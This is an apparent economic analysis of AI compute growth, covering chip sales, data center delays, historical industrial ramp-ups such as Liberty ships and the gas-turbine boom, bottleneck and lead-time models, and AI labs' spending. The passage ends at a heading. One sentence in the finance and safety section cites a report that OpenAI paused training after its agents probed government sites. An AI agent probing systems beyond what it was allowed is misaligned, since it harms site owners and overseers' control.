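Epoch's earlier sales data show the 2023 surge. Nvidia and Google together sold about 117,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2023 and 693,000 in the first quarter of 2024, 5.9 times as many. Nvidia had just started selling large numbers of H100s, and customers were replacing much weaker chips.

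Growth in spending also slowed over the same period, though less sharply. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products rose 3.4-fold in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024 and 2.6-fold in the next, according to Epoch AI's figures.

Growth also appears to have slowed further since 2024, though Epoch AI says this slowdown isn't statistically significant and may reflect a gap between chip generations. Its data ended in July 2026, before Nvidia had recorded any sales of Rubin. Buyers may have been waiting for the new chip, or Nvidia may have been moving production to it. The next quarter's data should help show whether the slowdown is real, because Nvidia took in about $20 billion from Rubin systems that quarter, but one strong launch quarter could exaggerate growth.

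The quarterly figures are also smoother than real sales, because Epoch AI spreads a company's sales evenly over its reporting period when that period doesn't match a calendar quarter. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, but it thinks they matter little because most of the world's AI chips are so new.

The total stock grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, according to an estimate Epoch made in early 2026, and 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate.

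Measured growth also depends on the unit. H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic speed, but serving AI agents also depends on memory and on the links between chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes Epoch's index of how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. By that index, the capacity of all chips sold grew 4.6-fold in the same year, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1. Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of this capacity but only half of the peak arithmetic. The index gives a theoretical maximum, and a Blackwell system reached about half of it in a test with the Kimi K3 model. Epoch expects this growth to slow because Rubin improves on Blackwell by less than Blackwell improved on Hopper.

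### How many projects open on time

Most estimates put the share of capacity that opens on schedule between a half and three-quarters. The historical Goldman Sachs figure is from *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built* (Goldman, 2026), and Sightline Climate's figures are from *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims).

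| Source | What it covers | On time |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Data center capacity in the past | About 72% |
| Sightline Climate | Capacity due in 2025 | About 64% |
| Sightline Climate | US capacity due in 2026 (forecast) | 50–70% |
| SynMax | US projects due in 2026 (forecast) | About 60% on time or less than three months late |
| Goldman Sachs | AI capacity due up to 2028 (forecast) | About half |

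The 64% is the share of announced capacity left after subtracting the 26% that Sightline found delayed and another 10% with a later start of commercial operation. SynMax makes its forecast by comparing progress visible from satellites with normal building times, which another research firm compiles from permits, public statements and on-site interviews.

Only the first two rows describe results. All the figures also depend on which announcements count as real projects, and a building that opens three months late can count the same as one that never opens. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate at Columbia Business School, expects developers to build 180 of the 565 gigawatts they are planning over the next decade.

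Goldman Sachs expects about half of planned capacity to open on time over the whole period to 2028, and construction starts are a useful check on that forecast. About 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 hadn't begun construction by August 2026, according to JPMorgan figures that Goldman reports. A normal build takes 18 to 24 months, so a project that started that August would finish in February 2028 at the earliest. At that pace, no more than 40% of the 2027 capacity would open that year. To reach half, builders would have to finish about a sixth of the unstarted capacity within 16 months. New Carlisle and Abilene each opened their first buildings that quickly, but neither had finished its campus by then.

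## What past industrial ramp-ups suggest

Industries that make heavy equipment have sometimes doubled or tripled their output in a year, but they have rarely kept that up for more than two or three years. AI's physical supply chain has been growing by roughly 80% a year, which is already fast by peacetime standards.

### Six ramp-ups

In the table below, yearly growth is one year's output divided by the previous year's, so 2× means output doubled. The gas figures come from the official US statistics discussed later. The others are rounded from commonly cited official and industry totals, and the fibre figures are the roughest.

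| Case | Starting output | Best yearly growth | How long it lasted | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft | 6,000 planes in 1940 | 3.2× (1941) | Three years, slowing to 1.8× in 1943 | Government orders and money, converted car plants |
| US merchant ships, mostly Liberty ships | About 1 million tons of carrying capacity in 1941 | 7× (1942) | Two years, with 2.4× in 1943 | One simple design, new shipyards, prefabricated sections |
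| US gas power plants | 15 GW added in 1999 | 1.8× (2002) | Three years, averaging 1.6× | Deregulation, high power prices |
| Optical fibre, worldwide | About 45 million km in 1998 | About 1.5× | Two to three years | Easy finance, exaggerated traffic forecasts |
| Solar panels, worldwide | About 8 GW installed in 2009 | 2.2× (2010) | Average of about 1.4× a year from 2005 to 2024 | Subsidies, falling costs, Chinese factories |
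| Electric-car batteries, worldwide | About 160 GWh in 2020 | 2.1× (2021) | Slowed to about 1.3× by 2024 | Subsidies, emission rules, Chinese factories |

The highest growth factors partly reflect small starting points. The United States built few merchant ships in 1941, so the first wave of new yards was enough to multiply output by seven.

Solar is the only case here that grew rapidly for almost two decades. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* estimates that solar costs fall about 20% each time production doubles. Production growing 1.4× a year doubles about every two years, so costs fall by roughly 10% a year, which attracts new buyers. AI chips also get cheaper per unit of compute, but mostly because of better designs. Making more of them has recently raised the price of memory.

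### Liberty ships and the limits of learning

The US government ordered Liberty ships, simple cargo ships based on a British design, from many yards at once to replace ships sunk by German submarines. The yards built about 2,700 of them between 1941 and 1945. The first took 244 days from the start of its hull to delivery, but by 1943 the average was about six weeks. One yard launched a ship less than five days after starting the hull, but this was a publicity effort, and much of the ship had been assembled beforehand. xAI's figure of 122 days in Memphis also excludes a lot of earlier work.

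Faster building also raised the number of ships that a yard could make:

ships per year = ships under construction × 365 ÷ days per ship

A yard building ten ships at a time would finish 15 a year if each took 244 days and 87 a year if each took 42. A shorter lead time can therefore raise a throughput limit when it frees workers and space for the next job. Data center builders benefit similarly if they finish a hall early and send its electricians to another.

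Economists often use Liberty ships as an example of learning by doing. In the usual model, the labour needed for the nth ship is

h = A × n⁻ᵇ

where A is the labour for the first ship and b measures how fast the yard learns. The model credits the whole fall in labour to experience, although the yards were also getting better equipment. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used records from the National Archives to measure that investment, and found that including it changed the estimated rate of learning.

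It's easy to see why with a second term for k, the equipment per worker:

h = A × n⁻ᵇ × k⁻ᵃ

Suppose labour per ship falls by 20% each time a yard doubles the number it has built. If equipment per worker also rises by 20% with each doubling, and a is 0.4, the extra equipment alone cuts labour by about 7%. Experience then accounts for a fall of about 14%, and the simpler model would overstate it. (These inputs are illustrative, not Thompson's.)

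Thompson also found that part of the yards' measured productivity gain came from lowering quality. Wartime ships suffered nearly 1,500 serious fractures, and three Liberty ships broke in two, though brittle steel and design faults were also to blame. AI builders have made similar trade-offs. Meta, for example, left out backup generators at its tents. Counts of finished ships or data halls don't measure this loss of quality.

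*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) estimates that the shipyards lost their accumulated skill much more slowly than earlier research suggested, and perhaps not at all. This is mildly encouraging for an industry that has to pause between projects.

The shipyards also benefited from repeating one design for years. When some yards switched to the faster Victory ship, they had to lay off workers temporarily or move them from building ships to altering the yard. Nvidia changes its designs much more often, and the trouble with its first GB200 racks shows that a design change can slow installation.

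### The gas-turbine boom and bust

The US gas-power boom around 2000 is probably the most useful case for AI, because private companies paid for it and some of the same manufacturers now supply data centers. The first column of figures comes from *Electric Power Annual 2006*, a report of official US power statistics by the Energy Information Administration (EIA), and the changes are calculated from that column.

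| Year | US gas capacity at year-end | Change during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 195 GW | +15 GW |
| 2000 | 220 GW | +24 GW |
| 2001 | 253 GW | +33 GW |
| 2002 | 313 GW | +60 GW |
| 2003 | 355 GW | +43 GW |
| 2004 | 371 GW | +16 GW |
| 2005 | 383 GW | +12 GW |
| 2006 | 388 GW | +5 GW |

Yearly additions quadrupled in three years and then fell by more than 90% in four. These figures are net changes, so they subtract retired plants and may include old plants that changed category. EIA's *Slower Growth for U.S. Electricity Generation in 2003* (2004) puts the capacity of all new US power plants in 2002 at 58 gigawatts, while Platts data printed in Power Magazine put it at 77 gigawatts. Both series peak that year. Gas accounted for 175 of the 187 gigawatts added from 2000 to 2003, according to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2004 with Projections to 2025*.

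Deregulation started the boom by letting independent companies build plants and sell power at market prices, according to EIA. High wholesale prices in 2000 and 2001 then led many developers to build at once. *Footnote to History*, from the University of Central Florida's RICHES history archive, says turbine makers rationed factory space and asked customers for reservation agreements with non-refundable deposits. It says sales peaked at more than 60 gigawatts a year, compared with 9 or 10 in the busy mid-1980s.

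Customers could cancel today's orders even if they have paid deposits. GE Vernova takes deposits for production slots, but customers also paid deposits in the last boom, and many still cancelled when the market declined.

GE was slow to forecast how far turbine orders would fall. In December 2001 its chief executive, Jeff Immelt, told analysts that orders could decline a "little" the next year (Oil & Gas Journal, *GE foresees turbine order slowdown in 2003*, 2001). Seven months later, GE (2002) forecast that its US orders and shipments would fall by 80% or more within two years, and announced about 2,500 job cuts. John Rice, who ran its power business, came to expect the whole market's new orders to be no more than 50 gigawatts a year, half the 2002 figure (Modern Power Systems, *GE shows the H turbine to the world*).

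GE's existing orders protected its earnings for a while. In its 2003 annual report, GE wrote that earnings from its power business grew 29% in 2002, the year it announced the cuts. In 2003, its sales of large gas turbines fell from 362 to 208, and the division's operating profit fell 35%. GE also wrote that it had foreseen the end of the "U.S. power bubble", which is hard to reconcile with Immelt's remark. A full order book can keep a factory busy and profitable well after new demand has weakened, so Nvidia's and GE Vernova's current sales are poor evidence about demand in 2029.

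There were also more new plants than the market needed. Efficient combined-cycle plants ran only about 34% of the time in 2003, though their owners had planned on 50 to 70%, according to EIA's *Recent mix of electric generating capacity additions more diverse* (2011). US electricity generation grew just 0.6% that year, while the price generators paid for gas rose by half.

The capacity did eventually prove useful. About half of the combined-cycle plants running in the United States in 2022 had opened between 2000 and 2006, according to EIA. But because these plants last for decades, they reduced demand for new turbines, and additions of combined-cycle capacity in 2022 were still about 80% below the old record. AI accelerators become obsolete much sooner, so a glut of them would probably clear faster, though their owners would also recover less of their money.

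### How the bust affects turbine makers today

Memories of the bust still influenced turbine makers' decisions in 2025. *Big gas turbine manufacturers aren’t ready to bet on the AI boom* (McDonnell, 2025) quotes Tim Holt, a Siemens Energy executive, who said that his industry had been through at least two recent booms and busts and "that's still in the DNA". Bill Newsom, who ran Mitsubishi's American power business, recalled cancelled orders, unsold turbines, empty factory space and layoffs. He also expected technology companies to order turbines they wouldn't need, just to secure a place in the queue.

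Newsom was planning to raise production by about 30%, less than was needed to fill the orders. Mitsubishi has since adopted a plan to double its capacity, so cautious manufacturers can become more willing to expand if demand lasts. Newsom thought the outlook was better than in the early 2000s because technology companies have more money than the independent power producers did. He also said long-term supply contracts would make it easier for manufacturers to expand.

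The gas turbine industry as a whole is still expanding slowly. *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle* (Luckow, 2026) reports that worldwide orders passed 100 gigawatts in 2025, the second-highest total on record, after the peak of the earlier boom. Manufacturers' plans would raise annual capacity by only about 30% by 2030, or 5 to 7% a year. In July 2026, an executive at Mitsubishi's power business told S&P Global that the bottleneck was the capacity of the whole supply chain, rather than demand or capital.

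GE Vernova was aiming for 70 to 80 large turbines a year by the end of 2026, up from about 50, according to Electrical Contractor's *Meeting the Moment*. GE sold more than four times as many in 2002. The two counts may define "large" differently, and the average turbine has grown, so the gap in gigawatts is smaller. Still, today's limit seems to be partly a result of the last bust. US orders averaged less than 10 gigawatts a year over the past two decades, by Luckow's figures, so factories and suppliers had little reason to keep their earlier capacity.

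### Epoch AI's study of demand shocks

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), an Epoch AI study, uses past ramp-ups to forecast what would happen if robots suddenly became useful for most physical work. It compares the yearly growth of six products before and after a war sharply increased demand. The last column is calculated from the study's figures.

| Product | Growth before | Growth after | After ÷ before |
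|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, Ukraine war | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1.0× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by about 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. This leaves out rubber at the top and drones at the bottom. They then apply the range to robots. In their scenario, factories make 200,000 humanoid robots a year at the end of 2027, and production is doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5× a year. Three years after a shock, yearly production would be between

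200,000 × (2.5 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million

and

200,000 × (2.5 × 2.2)³ ≈ 33 million,

which they round to 10–30 million.

Counting factories and parts provides a check on this result. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries, while refitting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. The main shortage would be precision gearboxes, whose current supply is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. With these limits, this method suggests that 5–10 million humanoids a year is plausible by the end of 2030. The historical method gives a higher answer mainly because it lets growth accelerate immediately, whereas companies would spend much of the first year building factories.

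The same correction matters more for chips than for precision gearboxes, which don't need a cleanroom and are made to tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres. Even an extension of TSMC's existing site in Tainan takes around two years to reach full output.

AI compute's current growth is better compared with the "after" column, where the median is about 2.4×. ChatGPT was the demand shock, and growth measured since then already includes its effect. Multiplying that growth by 1.4 to 2.2 would count that effect twice.

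### More units and better units

Sales of AI compute have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, close to that median. But a tank built in 1943 was not hugely more powerful than one built in 1942, while each generation of accelerator does much more arithmetic than the last. A fair comparison has to separate the two sources of growth:

growth in compute = growth in physical output × growth in performance per unit

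Packaging capacity is a reasonable measure of physical output because nearly all leading accelerators need packaging, and larger ones use more of each wafer. TSMC forecasts that its CoWoS capacity will grow roughly 1.8× a year. Dividing compute growth of 2.5× a year by that figure gives growth of about 1.4× a year in compute per packaging wafer. Compute per megawatt in the largest data centers has also risen by about 40% a year. These are rough checks on different things, but they suggest AI's physical output is growing about 1.8× a year.

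That is slower than American aircraft production, which grew an average of 2.4× a year from 1940 to 1943, and a little faster than the gas boom or electric-car batteries, which averaged about 1.6× a year. Electric-car batteries grew about sixfold in four years, from a much larger industrial base.

The older cases have a smaller version of the same problem. In 1944 the number of American military aircraft rose by only 12%, but their total weight rose by about 45% as factories switched to heavy bombers. Solar figures need little correction, because panel efficiency has risen only a few percent a year and manufacturers have added capacity almost entirely by making more panels.

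Manufacturers can lose sales when each unit of their product does more, as happened with optical fibre. In the late 1990s, new equipment let each fibre carry many colours of light at once, so operators could add capacity without laying more cable. Some telecom executives claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Most of the new fibre sat unused, and worldwide fibre sales roughly halved after 2001.

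Similarly, if compute per unit of hardware keeps improving by 1.4× a year and demand for compute grows at the same rate, accelerator makers' physical sales stop growing. A slowdown in demand growth could therefore leave new fabs half empty even if AI laboratories were still adding compute rapidly.

### Conversion, guaranteed buyers and missing failures

Wartime manufacturers had spare workers and plants left over from the Depression, and the US government freed whole factories for military work by stopping civilian car production in early 1942. Advanced chip factories have almost no idle capacity, though much of their output goes to customers outside AI. TSMC's conversion of N5 tools to N3 and the memory makers' switch from ordinary DRAM to HBM are the closest equivalents to converting a car plant to build bombers. But no government is ordering phone makers to stop production, so AI companies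 have to outbid them for chip capacity.

Wartime production grew through new facilities as well as converted ones. Many Liberty ships came from new yards, and Ford built a huge bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan. Even with government priority and no shortage of orders, the plant took about a year and a half from the start of construction to produce its first complete bomber, and longer to reach high output.

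The bigger difference is that the US government carried much of the risk, paying for much of the new plant and buying nearly everything it made. Mason argues in *Guns and Ice Cream* that this investment stayed useful after the military market vanished, because companies quickly turned much of it to civilian production. A private chipmaker has no such government backing and can't build for a market that might last only two years, because a fab takes about that long to build and needs many years of sales to pay for itself.

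AI suppliers now have more certainty about demand than an ordinary market offers, but less than a government guarantee would give them. Nvidia's $390 billion of purchase commitments and Micron's five-year contracts are firmer than most orders in the fibre boom. They still depend on AI companies continuing to earn or borrow enough money, whereas a government at war can usually raise the money it needs.

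A list of famous ramp-ups also makes rapid growth look more common than it is. People remember Liberty ships because the programme worked. The Swedish company Northvolt raised billions of dollars to build a European battery industry, but produced a small fraction of its planned output and went bankrupt in 2025. American utilities ordered many nuclear reactors in the 1960s and 1970s and later cancelled around half of them. Average growth across all the industries that promised to double their output would be lower than across only those that did.

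### The range these cases support

In the peacetime cases, physical output grew by an average of about 1.4× to 1.6× a year over several years, and by around 2× in the best years. If better chips keep adding 1.4× a year, the same physical growth would raise AI compute sales by about 2.0× to 2.2× a year. The recent rate of 2.5× is therefore possible, but it already requires faster physical growth than most of these industries sustained. If physical output grew as fast as wartime aircraft production, compute sales would grow about 3.4× a year. That would probably require governments or buyers to take on much more of the suppliers' risk, and building new factories would still delay it by about two years.

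These ranges apply only while demand lasts. US gas additions fell by 28% in 2003 and by another 64% in 2004. Two of the four peacetime industries had declines, and a forecast that allows only for faster or slower growth would leave out that possibility.

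## How much the delays slow the growth of compute and capability

The delay between ordering compute and running it slows growth only while the delay is getting longer. Growth also slows when a necessary input can't expand as fast as buyers want. Neither problem has held the leading AI laboratories back much so far. Their spending on compute has sped up since 2025, partly because they could take compute from the rest of the market, but that will get much harder around 2028.

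### The smallest limit sets the total

Suppose we convert every input into the amount of compute it could support in a year. Then

compute added = min(memory, wafers, packaging, halls, power).

The table shows what happens when suppliers relieve one shortage at a time. The numbers are illustrative, in millions of H100-equivalents a year.

| Input | At first | After doubling memory | After also adding 50% to wafers |
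|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Wafers | 33 | 33 | 50 |
| Packaging | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Halls | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Power | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Compute added | 30 | 33 | 38 |

Doubling the memory supply raises the total by only 10%, because wafers then run short. Increasing the wafer supply by 50% raises it by another 15%, until packaging runs short. The bottleneck has also shifted in practice. Packaging and memory probably limited accelerator output in 2025, N3 wafers were scarcer in 2026, and power may be the tightest limit around 2028.

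The model is too strict, because buyers can often substitute one thing for another, such as thinner memory stacks for thick ones. But substitution can't make up for a lasting difference in growth rates. Suppose the available power could support 1.5 times as many new chips as the industry makes this year. Power supply then grows 1.5× a year, while the power that new chips need grows 1.8×. The spare power runs out after

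ln(1.5) ÷ ln(1.8 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 2.2 years.

If the compute each megawatt supports grows 1.4× a year, growth in the compute added then drops from about 2.5× a year to 2.1×.

### Fixed and lengthening lags

Let g be the yearly growth factor of the compute that buyers have ordered, and L the lag in years before it runs. Then

running compute = ordered compute ÷ g^L.

With growth of 2.5× a year (g = 2.5) and a lag of two years (L = 2), buyers have ordered 6.25 times as much compute as they are running. With a lag of five to ten months, the earlier estimate for hyperscalers' capex, the ratio is 1.5 to 2.1. In both cases, running compute still grows 2.5× a year.

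If the lag lengthens by d years each year, running compute grows by a factor of only

g^(1 − d).

If the lag between ordering compute and running it lengthens by three months a year, annual growth in running compute falls from 2.5× to about 2.0×. When the lag stops lengthening, growth returns to 2.5×, although running compute stays further behind orders than before. One bad year for transformer or turbine supply therefore has little effect on long-run growth.

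### Edelman and Ho's argument

In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that lags do lengthen as investments get larger. They define lead time as the time from planning a new AI model to deploying it, and estimate it for each size of investment:

| Main constraint | Laboratory's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
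| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From this they conclude that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

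A longer lead time slows investment, in their view, because investors want evidence before they spend more. Investors might increase a laboratory's compute tenfold, see what the resulting products earn, and only then pay for the next step. Few would fund a thousandfold increase all at once. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

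Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2× a year. They took the growth rate from OpenAI's compute spending, which rose from around $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Continuing that trend would produce a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but they expected longer lead times to delay it until around 2035.

### Where the five-year delay comes from

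Simply adding a year to each tenfold increase delays the trillion-dollar cluster by a little under two years, to late 2032, rather than by five years. At 2.2× a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. Adding a year makes it 3.9, which is growth of about 1.8× a year. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfold steps, so it takes 7.1 years instead of 5.3.

The post doesn't give the formula behind its chart, but it says the delays "accumulate". This probably means investors wait for the results of each round before they start the next. Suppose every round multiplies compute by the same factor and takes as long as the lead time. If the lead time starts at one year, it reaches 2.8 years at $1 trillion and averages 1.9 years. Reaching $1 trillion then takes 1.9 times as long as it would if the lead time stayed at one year, or about ten years, ending in late 2035.

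The assumption that investors wait can explain the gap only if the lead time starts out short. The post's table gives a lead time of 2–3 years for an investment of $10–30 billion. If the lead time starts at two years, it averages 2.9 years, about 1.5 times its starting value, and the delay shrinks to 2.4 years.

Edelman and Ho are also inconsistent about the size of the effect. Near the end they write that lead times might rise by four months per tenfold increase "instead of 8 months", but their main estimate is a year. The table gives results for all three figures, and its last column assumes a starting lead time of one year.

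| Extra lead time per tenfold | Yearly growth, simple version | Delay, simple version | Delay if investors wait for each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.8× | 1.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 8 months | 1.9× | 1.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 4 months | 2.0× | 0.6 years | 1.6 years |

The shorter delays seem more plausible, because a company can build ten $30 billion sites in parallel. Ten sites take longer than one only if they need more chips, workers or turbines than suppliers can provide. Even the four to five years that a new chip factory takes become a fixed lag once manufacturers start new factories every year.

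AI labs also order the next round of compute before the current one is finished. Anthropic usually books its compute 12 to 18 months ahead and has committed to spend about $895 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Only about $70 billion of that is due within a year, and some of it is optional. The total includes up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX's AI unit, and Anthropic can leave its SpaceX agreement from early 2027 with 90 days' notice, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*.

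Still, uncertainty about revenue restrains orders. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"* reported in February 2026 Amodei's reasons for not ordering trillions of dollars of compute for 2027. He said that so much compute "can't be produced", and that ordering it would bankrupt Anthropic if its revenue arrived a year late.

The risk of ordering too little compute rises with the lead time. If a laboratory's revenue might grow either 5× or 10× a year, its high and low forecasts differ by a factor of two for next year and four for the year after. A laboratory that must order two years ahead and cautiously orders for the low forecast could end up with a quarter of the compute it needs. This shortfall stays fixed if the lead time is constant, but widens if lead times get longer.

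### Spending since the forecast

Laboratories' spending has accelerated since Edelman and Ho wrote. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put growth in compute spending at about 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year and up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 total.

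This is evidence against a slowdown soon after 2025, but weaker evidence about a delay that builds up over a decade. Laboratories mostly rent compute, so much of the lead time falls on the cloud companies that order chips and build data centers. Renting shortens a laboratory's own wait only while another company has compute to spare, as when Anthropic leased a running cluster from SpaceXAI and waited a matter of weeks.

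Higher prices also account for some of the growth in spending. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, because customers wanted more than it could serve. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* said in July 2026 that Google was reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Blackwell GPUs, about twice the open-market price. If a laboratory pays 30% more for the same hardware, spending four times as much buys only 3.1 times as many GPU-hours. Newer chips offset some or all of the price increase by doing more work per dollar.

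### Room to take a larger share

If a group of laboratories holds a share s of the world's compute and grows by a factor a each year while the total grows by w, its share reaches 100% after

ln(1 ÷ s) ÷ ln(a ÷ w) years.

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together used about 25% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, based on the middle of Epoch AI's range. If their compute grows 4× a year and the world's grows 2.5×, they would be using all of it in 2.9 years, or late 2028. If theirs grows 3× a year instead, it would take 7.6 years.

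They can't really take all of it, since Google and Meta have their own labs. Including those labs, the share at the end of 2025 was 38–51%, and growth of 4× a year would exhaust the rest in 1.4 to 2.1 years. A single lab can keep growing at that rate for longer by taking compute from the others. Anthropic had about 7% and could in principle grow faster than the world's total compute for five and a half years, but only if its rivals gave up nearly all of their compute.

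Once the laboratories can no longer take a larger share of the world's compute, total production has to grow as fast as their compute does. Epoch AI estimates that sustaining 4× annual growth would mean more than doubling capex every year, even with better chips. If compute per dollar improves by 30% a year, spending would have to grow about 3.1× a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $9 trillion in 2029, close to a tenth of today's world output. That could only happen if AI had already begun to speed up the whole economy.

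### Shifting compute to training

A laboratory can also train larger models by moving compute from other work into the training run. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute budget serving paying customers, down from 44% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At least 66% went to training, research and internal use. Final training runs take only a minority of research compute, so Anthropic could make them several times larger without serving fewer customers.

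A laboratory gains only once from giving its final training run a larger share of its compute. Raising the share from 10% to 40% would make the run four times as large, the same increase as one year of growth at Anthropic's recent rate. After that, the run can't grow faster than the laboratory's total compute. The larger share also leaves less compute for the experiments researchers need to improve the next model.

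Customers are competing for the same machines. In May 2026, Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. Anthropic has coped by serving customers more efficiently. Its revenue grew 14-fold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the cost of serving customers grew 2.3-fold.

### Longer training runs

For years, developers also increased training compute by running the same chips for longer. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites Epoch AI's estimate that, for frontier models since 2018, developers each year used 1.7 times as many chips, ran them 1.5 times as long, and got 1.4 times as much speed from each. Together, these increased training compute about 3.6-fold a year, with longer runs accounting for about a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

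This source of growth is nearly exhausted. A run that starts today mostly commits its developer to today's chips and methods, while a competitor that starts later can use better ones. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about 3× a year and hardware value 1.35×. If a run lasts T years and ends on a fixed date, its useful compute is proportional to

T × (3 × 1.35)^(−T),

which is largest when T = 1 ÷ ln(4.05) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch's median estimate for the longest worthwhile run, which has a 90% interval of 6 to 14 months.

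Epoch expected frontier runs to reach that length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stop getting longer, the other two factors give growth of only 2.4× a year. To keep up the old rate, developers would have to increase the number of chips about 2.5× a year instead of 1.7×. Compute at the largest data center has recently grown 3.3× a year, almost fast enough to match the old rate, but a developer would get the full benefit only by using the whole site for one model.

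### More from each chip

Hardware that suits the work can help more than its peak speed suggests. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that, by Epoch AI's index of agent requests, one Nvidia GB300 can serve eight times as many requests as an H200 from the previous generation, but a Rubin can serve only about 2.2 times as many as a GB300.

More efficient software also frees machines for training without new data centers. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency.

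### Finance and safety pauses

Money hasn't been the immediate limit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces almost $50 billion of debt raised for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google's TPUs. Broadcom agreed to cover part of any losses on $30 billion of that, and those lenders accepted lower interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such protection and carries 8.5% interest.

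Borrowing on this scale works as long as revenue keeps growing. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. Revenue rose 47% in that quarter, so Anthropic may well be able to pay, but a sharp slowdown in sales would quickly make finance the tightest limit.

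Safety concerns have also interrupted training. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described a broader pause in September, which OpenAI said would last until it was confident in new safeguards. A pause leaves the chips in place, so it delays models without reducing the world's compute. At 4× annual growth, a two-week delay leaves a laboratory about 5% behind where it would have been. But if each new generation of models needs a longer pause than the last, the effect is the same as a lengthening lag.

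Pauses could also reduce compute if buyers cut their orders. Invesco's *Are we slowing down AI progress?* says a deliberate slowdown threatens one of the two main sources of demand for compute, better models, but predicts that the other, use of existing models, will keep growing. Invesco is an investment firm with an interest in a long boom, but the argument is sensible because Anthropic already has more customers than it can serve.

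### The case for a slowdown after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that spending will stop growing before it reaches an absolute physical limit. It estimates that the computing power of frontier training systems grows about 3.55× a year, with 1.4× coming from more computing power per dollar and 2.35× from higher spending. At that rate, a system costing around $25 billion in 2026 would be followed by one costing $140 billion in 2028 and another costing $770 billion in 2030. According to the essay, the 2030 system would be impossible unless AI had become an enormous commercial success.

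If spending then stays flat, compute grows only 1.4× a year. At that rate, it would take another 22 years to repeat the growth of about 2,000-fold that the essay expects between 2022 and 2028.

One commenter replies that this exaggerates the slowdown. He starts from physical supply instead of money, and guesses that chip production could still grow 1.3× a year and performance per unit of silicon 1.2×. Together, these would make compute grow 1.56× a year, which shortens the 22 years to 17. Another commenter points out that chip designers' profit margins could shrink, which would make compute cheaper. The essay's author answers that removing even a 60% margin would save less than three years, because the margin can be removed only once.

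Current building plans fit the essay's dates fairly well. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks for mid-2028, Microsoft's Fairwater, would cost about $86 billion at Epoch's usual rate. That is below the $140 billion path, although a company could reach that figure by linking sites.

If spending went flat, however, the growth of compute would slow gradually over several years. Suppose the world's stock of compute has been growing 2.5× a year, and spending then freezes while compute per dollar keeps rising 30% a year. If nobody retires old chips, the stock grows 1.8× in the first year after the freeze, 1.6× in the second and 1.5× in the third.

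### From compute to capability

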